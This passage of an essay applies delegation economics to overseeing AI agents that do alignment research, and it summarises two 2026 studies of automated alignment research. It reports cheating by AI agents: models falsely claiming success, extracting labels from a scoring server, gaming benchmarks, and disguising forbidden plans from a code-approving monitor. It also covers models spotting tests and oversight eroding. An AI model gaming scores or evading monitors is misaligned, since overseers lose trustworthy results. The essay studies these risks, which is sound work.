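**She delegates within limits.** The agent may choose any setting up to a cap. Ball and Gao (2023) show in *Benefiting from Bias* that the best cap is the setting she would choose herself if she knew only that θ was high enough for the cap to matter. The cap starts to matter at θ = t, where it equals the agent's favourite setting, t + 0.1. If she knew only that θ was between t and 1, she would choose (t + 1)/2. Setting the two equal gives t = 0.8 and a cap of 0.9. For θ below 0.8 she loses 0.01, as under full delegation. Above 0.8 the setting stays at 0.9 and is off by at most 0.1 in either direction. Her expected loss is 0.008 + 0.0007, or 0.0087.

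Even a crude transfer of the decision cuts her loss to a third of what it is when she listens to the agent and decides herself. An agent that expects her to correct its bias gives her less precise information, and in this example the lost precision adds more to her loss than the bias would. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a principal does better to delegate than to listen, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with her uncertainty. With a uniform θ and squared losses, full delegation is better than deciding alone only while the bias is below about 0.29, where its square reaches 1/12.

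Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. But Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, showed that delegation loses this advantage in another plausible model of the same choice. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether vetoes help in general, but an overseer who mainly fears rare disasters has more reason to want one than a manager who cares about average profit.

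The economist Bengt Holmström introduced the idea of choosing a set of permitted decisions and letting the agent pick among them in 1977. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found the best set in a more general model and showed that it is a single unbroken range when the two parties' preferences are similar enough. A cap works well because it stops the agent only where its bias would do the most harm. The overseer can choose a sensible cap without knowing the right setting, as long as they know how the agent is biased and which settings are plausible.

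The advantage of a cap depends on how often high settings are right. *Relational Delegation*, an earlier paper by Alonso and Matouschek (2004), shows that to get accuracy at high values of θ, the principal must accept the agent's overshooting at low ones. If high values are rare enough, she does better to ignore the agent and use her own best guess. An overseer who expects almost every new method to deserve a weak setting may be in this position.

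Less drastically, the overseer can keep the decision but limit her own choices. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, study a principal who commits in advance to a short list of decisions and picks from it after hearing the agent. Suppose the lab's rules allow only the settings 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the agent reports that θ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the overseer would like to choose 0.2, which is not on the list. The settings 0.1 and 0.3 are equally good for her, so she can choose whichever the agent prefers. The agent then has no reason to exaggerate, and her expected loss falls to about 0.011, close to her loss under full delegation. The paper shows that in some cases this arrangement beats delegation.

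All these results assume that the agent already knows θ. Ball and Gao study an agent that has to work to learn it and might prefer not to. In the example, an agent that has learned nothing would choose 0.6, its best guess plus its bias. If the overseer forbids settings around 0.6, an uninformed agent has only options it dislikes, which gives it a reason to investigate. Ball and Gao also find that, for some levels of effort that investigating requires, a principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, because the ban then does her less harm. Such a ban may not work on an AI whose effort depends mainly on the computing time it gets, but it could be useful against an agent that tends to propose the same safe-looking experiment whatever the question.

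### When the bias is unknown or the damage is large

The ranking depends on the overseer knowing the agent's bias, which alignment researchers cannot take for granted. Suppose there is a nine-in-ten chance that the bias is 0.1, as before, and a one-in-ten chance that it is 1. Full delegation now loses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.109 on average. It drops from the second-best arrangement to the worst, and is worse even than ignoring the agent.

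| Arrangement | Loss with a known bias of 0.1 | Loss with a one-in-ten chance of a bias of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone (0.5) | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Listen (0.15 or 0.65) | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| Delegate fully | 0.010 | 0.109 |
| Delegate with a cap of 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.032 |

(The second figure for listening assumes that she responds to each report as before.) The cap works best, because the strongly biased agent can go no higher than 0.9. Lowering the cap to about 0.75 would reduce the loss to 0.025. But a cap is enough only because both versions of the agent push upwards. If the agent might want the setting too low for the method to have any effect, the overseer also needs a floor, and she uses less of what the agent knows with each limit she adds.

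*Friend or Foe* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which a human designer does not know whether the AI wants to help or hurt them. The designer has some data about which choices work, while the AI knows the full truth. This is closer to the worry about scheming than a small, steady bias is, because a hostile agent would choose the worst setting the overseer allowed rather than one at a fixed distance from her favourite.

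Testing the agent beforehand might reduce the uncertainty. *Friend or Foe* describes an earlier model in which a principal who can run enough tests gets the best possible outcome, provided that the AI has imperfect recall. In that model, misaligned AIs either slip up eventually or behave well to avoid being caught. To rely on such tests, the overseer of a capable agent would have to be sure that the agent could not tell a test from real work.

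Squared losses on a limited scale also leave out disasters. With a known bias of 0.1, even the worst arrangement loses only 0.083 on average. But suppose the training method also has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a hidden flaw that causes a loss of 99 at any setting above zero. The expected loss of each of the four arrangements then rises by 0.99, far more than the differences between them. Leaving the dial at zero, which amounts to refusing the method, becomes the best choice, with an expected loss of about 0.33.

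If the possible damage has no upper limit, even a very small chance of a flaw can outweigh everything else. The overseer then has to reconsider whether to accept the method at all. Limits still help if the damage depends on something she can restrict, such as the size of the model on which the agent tries the method, but not if any use could be disastrous.

### Approval after the fact

The agent could start training with the new method without asking for permission, while the overseer keeps the power to stop the training. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. Their political example is a president who has wide powers but can lose them through impeachment.

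Let B = 1, L = 99 and p = 0.9 again, and suppose that reversing a bad method in time results in a loss of c instead of 99. If c is 0, a later check has to catch 91% of bad methods, the same share as an earlier check. If c is 1, it has to catch about 92%, and if c is 5, about 96%. Once c is above 9, even a perfect check is not enough, because undoing the one bad method in ten loses more than the nine good ones gain.

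Letting the agent start first therefore makes sense only if the overseer can learn much more by watching the method at work than by reading the proposal. Suppose a review beforehand would catch 80% of bad methods, too few to be useful, but a check during training would catch 97%, with a loss of 5 for reversing a method. Letting the agent start would then bring her a small gain of about 0.1 per method. Trying the method on a small model first would help more, because it reduces both the loss from reversal and the possible damage. But a large model might not react to the method in the same way.

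How much the overseer loses by reversing a decision also determines which faults she corrects. If stopping loses her 5, she will knowingly leave a fault that does damage of 4, and several such faults may add up over successive models. She loses more by reversing as other work comes to depend on the method, and most once a model trained with it is being used for research. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats reversibility as one of the features that should decide how to delegate a task. It recommends stricter controls on an agent that deletes a database than on one that drafts an email. By that standard, adopting a training method is at first more like drafting an email and later more like deleting a database, so the overseer has her best chance to intervene early, when she knows least.

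### Delegation that rests on a promise

Full delegation and delegation up to a cap both assume that the overseer leaves the dial where the agent sets it, but she has a strong reason to change it. If the agent sets it at 0.6, she can work out that θ is 0.5 and turn the dial back to that. An agent that expects this will choose a higher setting to begin with, and she ends up with the vague reports she would get by merely listening. Her loss then rises from 0.0087 back to 0.031.

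Nothing outside the relationship prevents a boss from overruling an employee at any time, so delegation inside a firm is only a promise not to. The economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy argued in 1999 that delegated decision rights are always "loaned, not owned", a phrase that Alonso and Matouschek quote in *Relational Delegation*. This seems to apply even more strongly to an AI agent, because the lab can also retrain it or shut it down.

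Alonso and Matouschek ask when such a promise is believable. Their principal deals with a long series of agents, each of whom stays for one decision, and after each decision everyone learns what θ was. If she breaks her word once, later agents tell her only as much as they would tell someone who had promised nothing. In the example, overruling an honest choice gains her 0.1², or 0.01, today. Keeping her word saves her 0.031 − 0.0087, or about 0.022, on every later decision. The promise therefore holds if

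0.01 ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × 0.022,

where δ is the weight she gives to the next decision compared with the present one. This requires a δ of at least 0.31. If she cares less about the future than that, she can credibly offer only a short menu of settings.

Aghion and Tirole describe a looser promise that would suit an alignment lab better. A superior can build a reputation for stepping in only when a project would do her real harm, and for letting others pass even when she knows she would have chosen differently. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping because she understands the proposal and chooses to let it pass. But an outsider might see the same long list of approvals in a lab's records either way.

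How far this applies to AI agents is uncertain. A new copy of an agent may not know how the overseer treated earlier copies, although the lab could give it the record. People may also never learn the true θ for a training method, and then they can't tell whether the overseer overruled a good choice or a bad one. The argument matters only if the agent distorts its reports to get its way. If training had made it report θ truthfully even when it expected the overseer to overrule it, she could set the dial herself without losing anything and would not need to promise anything.

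If an agent does shade its reports, the overseer's promises to it are weakest for decisions that the lab makes only once. If she believes that a particular training run will settle the lab's future, she has little reason to protect her reputation with later agents. An agent that understands this will expect her to overrule it, and will tell her less about the method when she most needs to know.

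## What people can verify in alignment research

An overseer can reject bad research only if she can tell it is bad. An agent that exaggerates to get its way makes this harder. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that a lab could reach a disastrously wrong conclusion about a model's safety even if none of its agents had a hidden aim.

### How research could mislead without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about automated alignment research that looks convincing and survives human review but contains an error nobody notices, so that a lab releases a misaligned system it believes to be safe. They set aside cases where an agent sabotages the research, or where people and agents together find no way to align the next system. A lab that finds no solution at least knows it has failed and can hold the system back.

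Such errors can come from training. If the people who rate an agent's work during training systematically misjudge some kind of question, the agent learns to give the wrong answers they approve of. People who make the same misjudgements then review its papers.

Models already misreport their work. In tests from April 2026 that Bowkis and colleagues cite, developers gave models impossible coding tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, though newer models have since replaced both. These faults were easy to catch because the developers knew the tasks were impossible. Researchers have no similar known answer to check against when they judge whether an experiment would expose a dishonest model.

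### What a proxy measure reveals

Researchers want to know whether a system would do serious harm if it had a real opportunity. They can't safely give it the opportunity and watch, so they measure a *proxy*, such as its answers on an honesty test or the effect of a training method on a smaller model. Someone then has to judge how much the proxy reveals about the system's alignment.

Suppose a model answers truthfully on 98 of 100 questions in an honesty test. A dishonest model might score as well if it recognised the test, or if the questions gave it no reason to lie. The result halves the odds that the model is dishonest if a dishonest model would score 98 half as often as an honest one, but it is no evidence either way if both would score 98 equally often. Researchers can try the test on models they have deliberately trained to lie, but those may lie differently from a model that learned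 to lie by accident.

Training an agent to make these judgements runs into the same difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues consider a lab that wants an agent to design experiments that reveal dishonesty. The lab cannot reliably grade the designs, so it trains the agent on an easier task, predicting the results of existing honesty tests. The agent may learn a lot about what drives models' behaviour, but the lab cannot check whether that helps the agent design better experiments.

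### Ten papers that share an assumption

The other hard judgement is how to combine evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that agent N has written ten papers, each offering evidence that agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten rely on the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants might behave like humans. The example has no numbers, so the ones below are illustrative.

Suppose the overseer starts with a 20% chance that agent N+1 is scheming. The odds are then 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Each paper, taken alone, halves them.

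If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 0.25 × (1/2)¹⁰, a chance of 0.024%. If they all repeat one piece of evidence in different words, the odds halve only once, to 0.125, and the chance is still 11%.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that the papers would then look equally reassuring whether or not the agent was scheming. The ten papers together multiply the odds by

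0.9 × 1/1024 + 0.1 = 0.101,

which leaves a chance of about 2.5%. That is a hundred times higher than the estimate that treats the papers as independent, although no individual paper contains a mistake.

| How the ten papers are related | Factor applied to the odds | Chance of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.001 | 0.024% |
| 1% chance that a shared assumption is false | 0.011 | 0.27% |
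| 10% chance that it is false | 0.101 | 2.5% |
| 30% chance that it is false | 0.301 | 7.0% |
| All repeat one piece of evidence | 0.5 | 11% |

More research of the same kind hardly helps. With a 10% doubt about the assumption, even a hundred papers would leave the chance at 2.4%. One more paper that halved the odds without relying on the assumption would lower the chance from 2.5% to 1.2%. Work that reduced the doubt about the assumption from 10% to 1% would lower the chance to 0.27%.

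If a wrong approval would do 99 times as much harm as a correct approval does good, the overseer should approve only when the chance of scheming is below 1%. She would approve in the first two rows of the table and refuse in the other three. Her decision therefore depends on how much she doubts the shared assumption, which none of the ten papers measures.

A reviewer may not know that several papers share an assumption. Two papers that use the same technique are easy to spot, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that several papers can depend on each other as a group even when no two of them do. The dependence can also appear suddenly. If agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once. Banks had a similar problem in 2008, after they valued bundles of mortgages using correlations estimated while house prices were rising.

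Engineers who write safety arguments can use Bayesian belief networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. This should help with the dependencies people know about. The overseer could also ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, which would be easier to combine, but she would then be trusting its judgement of which papers matter.

Or she could discount everything AI agents write. If she let each paper cut the odds by a tenth rather than a half, she would need 31 independent papers instead of five to get the chance below 1%. This protects her from some false confidence, but she also learns much less from good research, and the discount doesn't correct for an assumption that all the papers share.

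### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers also choose poor proxies and count the same evidence twice. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect the problem to be worse when AI does the research.

Training an AI system on human ratings removes the errors that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss. This optimisation pressure concentrates the remaining errors where reviewers are weakest. Human scientists also want approval from journals and employers, but nobody has adjusted their brains over many thousands of graded attempts to get it.

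AI agents also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. That is easy to fix once someone sees it, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the wording of a test could reveal that it is a test without any reviewer noticing.

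Copies of one agent share their weights, training process and data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes, whereas ten human research groups would tend to make different ones. Agents can also produce far more research than people, which creates more places for hidden overlaps and gives reviewers more to check. A solution for a much more capable system might also depend on concepts that people cannot understand.

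These reasons don't all matter equally today. Any lab that runs many copies of one model already has copies with shared weights, whereas arguments beyond human understanding are mostly a worry about later systems. A lab can also limit the volume of research it accepts. The combined effect, compared with human research, is unknown and hard to test. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers faulty AI work without warning and counting how many flaws they find. If they miss simple flaws, they will probably miss subtle ones too. But the proposal's author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work in its current form.

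### Where the right to reject still has force

Aghion and Tirole's distinction between hard and soft information fits these tasks well, although applying it here is an inference. On a crisp task the agent can give the overseer hard information, which she can check herself, but on a fuzzy task she mostly has to trust what the agent tells her.

Leike's 2022 post *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* relied on the principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it. This is clearly true of some tasks, such as factoring a number, where anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors, however hard they were to find. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call formal theorem proving the purest case, because a proof checker accepts or rejects the agent's work without relying on the agent's judgement. But the overseer of an alignment project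 still has to decide whether the theorem's assumptions hold for the model she is about to release. *Automation collapse*, a post on the Alignment Forum, is more sceptical about safety research in general, saying that researchers do not yet have well-developed arguments that people can recognise when automated safety work is correct.

Much research is also harder to check than it needs to be. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. These are public systems, and a lab can demand complete records from its own agents, which is one of the easier ways to extend what an overseer can check.

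Suppose she gets full records for the ten papers on scheming. She can confirm that the agents ran the experiments as described and that the code and statistics are correct. The chance of scheming could still be anywhere from 0.024% to 11%, because that range comes entirely from how the papers relate to each other and to the question. Her real authority therefore covers only whether the experiments count as properly done, while the decision about the release effectively belongs to whoever judges what they mean.

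The difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks matters most when the person overseeing an AI's research wants to reject its work. Demanding a proof or a successful rerun works on a crisp task, but on a fuzzy one she may get only a longer explanation that she can't judge either, so her right to refuse is much less effective.

Agents take over tasks one at a time, so a lab could lose control gradually without ever deciding to give it up. A reader commenting on a later post by Leike points out that even writing research code involves fuzzy choices, such as which results to plot and which patterns to flag. Nobody has time to check all of these choices.

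### The case for starting with experiments

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) is more hopeful. Carlsmith, a philosopher, worked at the funder Open Philanthropy at the time and has since joined Anthropic. The essay sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, as when Anthropic had AI agents reduce faults that public benchmarks measure. Other work resembles *normal science*, such as biology or physics, where people argue about what results mean but can settle many arguments with further experiments or mathematics. People have to judge *conceptual research* before any such test is available, so they can only think and argue about it.

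Whether research counts as conceptual in this sense depends on how people can check it, not on how deep its ideas are. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it falls outside the category because physicists could check it against observations. (Cotton-Barratt uses the term more broadly.) Carlsmith's typical examples are philosophy and forecasts about the far future, where people have a much worse record of reaching agreement than in the experimental sciences.

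Much alignment research counts as normal science on this scheme. For example, researchers found that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways. Other teams can repeat the experiment with different code and models, and test explanations against the results. Carlsmith thinks the field has advantages over biology, because researchers can inspect a model's internals and run experiments at computer speed.

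The plan is to automate this kind of research first and use a great deal of it to learn how to evaluate the rest. One experiment would keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then have physicists from other fields try to reproduce them with the model's help. If they succeeded, their method might also help people judge alignment work beyond their own expertise. Another experiment would train a model on easy problems and test whether it behaved well on somewhat harder ones that people can still grade. The results would provide evidence about its behavior on problems that people can't grade.

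This is a reasonable start, and Bowkis and colleagues recommend some very similar experiments. But the last inference, from problems people can mark to problems they can't, is another judgement about a proxy, because nobody can check directly whether the model's behaviour carries over.

The two sides are also closer than they seem. Carlsmith accepts that an argument for a system's safety is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. In the example above, even if all ten papers were excellent normal science, the overseer would still have to combine them. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can do this themselves, at least until AI matches the best human alignment researchers. So the main disagreement is over how well people can combine the evidence, and for how long.

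*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), written at Anthropic, makes the optimistic case. Leike argues that researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment. People should also be able to understand the work of an AI that does research at a human level, Leike argues, because alignment research is their own field. Leike adds that decisions requiring research taste take up very little of the team's time, so automating the rest would help enormously even if people kept making those decisions.

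The point about time is true but may mislead. In the ten-paper example, judging the shared assumption might take an afternoon, but that judgment changes the answer a hundredfold. Leike also suggests asking models to replicate their most interesting results many times. That would catch careless errors and flukes, but not a false assumption shared by every replication. According to the post, Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though its scalable oversight research focused on them for a good part of 2025.

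Some newer evidence suggests that AI is getting better at conceptual work. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models judge arguments about philosophy and AI risk, among other skills. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and the best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91. The researchers asked for ratings of individual arguments because people can often agree that an objection is good without agreeing on the final answer. Raters agreed with each other more than with the models.

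However, one researcher rated nearly all of the 1,461 arguments, so the largest part of the index measures agreement with a very small group of experts. This measure is useful where the experts are right, but if their judgement is systematically flawed, a model could score as high as possible by learning the same flaw.

### Relying on experts nobody else can check

People who rely on science often can't check it themselves. A reader who doesn't understand string theory can still trust a textbook because of its authors' reputation and the review it went through. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, as opposed to judging the claims directly. A comment on Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) gives a higher-stakes example. Before the first nuclear test, US Army officers had to take the physicists' word that it would not set the atmosphere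 on fire.

This is a fair reply to anyone who demands that an overseer understand every step, since experts often hold real authority and the results are often good. But the officers had reasons to trust the physicists apart from the calculations. Several people could check the work separately, and the physicists would die too if they were wrong.

Carlsmith observes that a researcher usually has good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good work, and that similar evidence about an AI may be harder to get. If the research is meant to find out whether systems like this AI can be trusted, its overseer can't simply assume that it is trying to do good work. A record of good results on tasks people can check would help, but its value for tasks they can't check depends on how well the AI's behaviour carries over to them.

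Even honest experts leave some questions unsettled. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that people had spent ten years trying to decide between Yudkowsky's views on alignment and those of Paul Christiano, another prominent researcher. Both were human and, as far as anyone knew, sincere.

### Whether later work would correct the mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues accept that scientists are often wrong at first and that later work usually corrects them. They credit the progress of physics more to repeated testing than to good individual judgement. Repeated testing works less well in fields such as psychology, where conclusive tests are harder to run. They think it could fail completely in alignment, because the event that exposed an overly optimistic safety assessment might itself be a catastrophe.

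Griffin describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a new drug on patients is very informative but may kill them, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but much less informative. A company that wants an AI to make money can start it on imaginary trades, then let it make real ones, and then let it run a business. Each step is riskier than the last, but the company can usually survive a failure. Alignment researchers may have no such steps between testing on imperfect proxies and releasing a system powerful enough to do irreversible harm.

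People can get some safe feedback on present systems and correct errors in the normal way, because many failures show up in ordinary use and do limited damage. Leike reports that several models from 2025 lied or cheated at worrying rates, and that simple changes to training then made their successors behave much better. In one case, Anthropic found that a set of training data had made Claude Opus 4.5 unusually aware of being tested. It removed the data, and the final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned.

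*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise finds that more capable models have become more aligned on several measures, but not fast enough for the higher stakes that come with their abilities. Labs also can correct only the problems they observe. If they keep training until those problems disappear, the model may be fixed, or it may still have problems that their tests miss.

Carlsmith argues that we can sometimes predict what will happen in a situation we can't test. For example, before you hand your friend Bob a knife, you can be confident that he won't stab you. That is true, but your confidence also draws on a lifetime of experience with other people who held knives. For a new AI system, the nearest equivalent is experience with its predecessors, and how much we can infer from that depends heavily on how similar successive systems are. Leike expects systems to change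 gradually enough for labs to adapt their safeguards as they go. Griffin lists how similar successive systems will be among the main points of disagreement.

Gradual change helps only if someone catches the mistakes in time. In the earlier example of ten safety assessments that each had a 2% chance of passing a scheming agent, catching half of the mistakes before they did damage would cut the overall risk from 18% to about 10%. If all ten assessments could go wrong only through the same doubtful assumption, the chance of any mistake would be 2%. But a mistake would then affect all ten, so the later assessments would not help anyone catch it.

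A lab could improve its feedback by giving each new agent some months of work whose failures people would notice and survive, such as ordinary programming, before letting it help assess its successor. That would probably expose carelessness and a good deal of dishonesty. It would not expose an agent that misbehaves only when it has a real chance to do serious harm, so the lab would still have to judge that risk from proxies.

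## What happened when AI systems ran alignment research

In April and August 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which AI agents ran alignment research from the first idea to the finished result. In both studies, the researchers picked problems with a numerical score, so the agents could tell whether they were making progress. The agents outscored experienced people, and some of the agents cheated.

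### April: a weak teacher and a strong student

*Weak-to-strong supervision* is a small version of the problem of overseeing an AI that knows more than people do, in which a weak AI model takes the place of the people. The weak model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to do as well as it would have with correct labels.

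Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models, with a student about eight times the size of the teacher. In the main task, a model had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The researchers measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

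A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. If the student reaches 64.6% with the teacher's labels, its PGR is 0.23, and if it reaches 79.4%, its PGR is 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in another five days. Together, the copies used about 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000.

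Each agent could train models in its own isolated workspace and share findings and code with the others on a forum. A separate server held the correct labels for the test. The agents sent it their predictions as often as they liked, and it returned a score.

The comparison favours the agents because they could invent methods, while the two researchers tuned existing ones. Wen and colleagues also accept that unlimited submissions made it possible for the agents to tune their methods against the test data. The better evidence comes from two new tasks, judging whether a maths solution or a piece of code was correct. The researchers tested the agents' best method on both and could adjust its settings but not its design. It reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, where the best human-tuned method got about half as much. Anthropic reports that the agents' second-best method reached 0.75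 on maths but made the student worse on code.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The method estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and combines the teacher's label with the student's own prediction. It had scored 0.78 on the small models, but it improved Sonnet 4's result by only half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that the way they obtained the large model's prediction was too crude. One failed attempt is weak evidence that such methods don't scale, but the study contains no evidence that they do.

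### How the April agents cheated

Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to game. In the coding task, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect answers at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not guess from the difficulty alone. The agents found other ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. It ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer.
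- On code, agents ran the programs and saw which ones worked. They also worked out which solutions came from the same AI model, and which models were usually right.
- Agents trained the same model many times from different random starting points, kept the luckiest version and used it to train the next one.
- Agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server. They changed one prediction, resubmitted, and checked whether the score went up. With only two possible answers, a single change reveals the right one. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of.

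The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work, because the agents budgeted their submissions under looser limits. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught and kept the main search to the chat task, which was harder to game.

They had also set aside harder maths and coding problems to test whether a method generalised. Some of the shortcuts worked on those too, because the most common answer is often right even on hard problems. A method could therefore pass the generalisation test without providing any evidence about learning from a weak teacher.

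### August: ten failures and stricter rules

Chen and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 a more practical job: to train ten common faults out of small open models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel, in a repeated loop:

1. Four other AI agents survey the published methods before the search begins, and the five researchers can add to the survey as they go.
2. Each researcher agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, then chooses a training method.
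3. It writes a short paper explaining the method, with no results in it.
4. AI monitors check the paper and the code.
5. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
6. A separate program scores the model and posts the result for all five agents to see.

The search ran for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

The researchers measured each fault with three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated what share a method closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score 0, while one that closed 60% on all three would score 60%.

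Several of the safeguards address problems from April. For each fault, the researchers hid one benchmark under a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they had no individual answers to flip. Software froze each paper before the agent saw its score, so the agent could not rewrite its reasoning to suit the outcome.

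A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a more capable model. Another monitor rejected code that did something materially different from what the paper described. An agent that edited its code after approval had to apply again, and the scoring program rejected anything unapproved.

| Fault | Behaviour the agents tried to reduce | Gap closed |
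|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a flawed measure of the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Saying under pressure what the model knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the material it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it should not | 57% |
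| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For each fault, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing kept their benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also usually helped in Petri, an audit in which one AI invents situations and tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation. These results are much stronger evidence than high scores on the benchmarks the agents could see.

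The side effects were larger than the first version of the paper suggested. Anthropic published that version as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its abstract said the methods preserved the models' general abilities. The latest version drops "reliably" from the title, limits it to "well-characterized" failures, and says the methods "largely" preserve those abilities.

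The change was needed because the methods passed despite lowering scores on an instruction-following test. Scores fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The rule rejected a model only if its range of plausible scores lay entirely below the original model's, so with 200 test questions, a model's score had to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points for it to fail.

### The comparison with human researchers

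Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, had written a paper on at least one of the faults, and had up to eight hours per idea. On each of the seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general abilities.

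The people could not test their ideas, see the scores and try again, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They also note that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates it. For example, if 150 methods each truly closed 50% of the gap and every score had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 63%, even though all the methods were equally good.

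On deception, Anthropic reports 85% for the agents, averaged over the best methods from several runs, and 20% for people, averaged over six people's proposals. But the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both used the same basic approach, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked plainly.

The result still matters for a lab deciding how to use its staff. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for each of the study's human researchers, and it could work all night, using the score from each method to choose the next. When the score is a good measure of success, this gives the agent a large advantage even if a person's first idea is just as good.

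### Whether the agents needed human direction

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could help by telling the agents where to start. They compared 30 new runs that each began from one human-written idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose for themselves. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. The ideas made the search more varied at first, but the agents converged on similar methods within about 20 attempts.

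In April, human direction had helped a lot. The researchers gave each agent a short, vague starting point, such as inspecting the student's internal workings or changing the weight of different training examples. Agents without one soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human baseline, or less than 0.7. More detailed control, such as a fixed workflow or a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, lowered performance.

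The studies used different models on different problems, so it is unclear which difference explains the change. The August agents may have benefited from already having a survey of good published methods. The survey also limits the finding, because every agent in August, with or without a human starting point, read work by human researchers, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy built on one published technique. The agents managed without a person to choose among existing ideas, but the study did not test how they would perform without access to that earlier work.

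### Cheating under the August rules

After each run, AI monitors read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved the code. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None of the 39 was among the methods the study reported.

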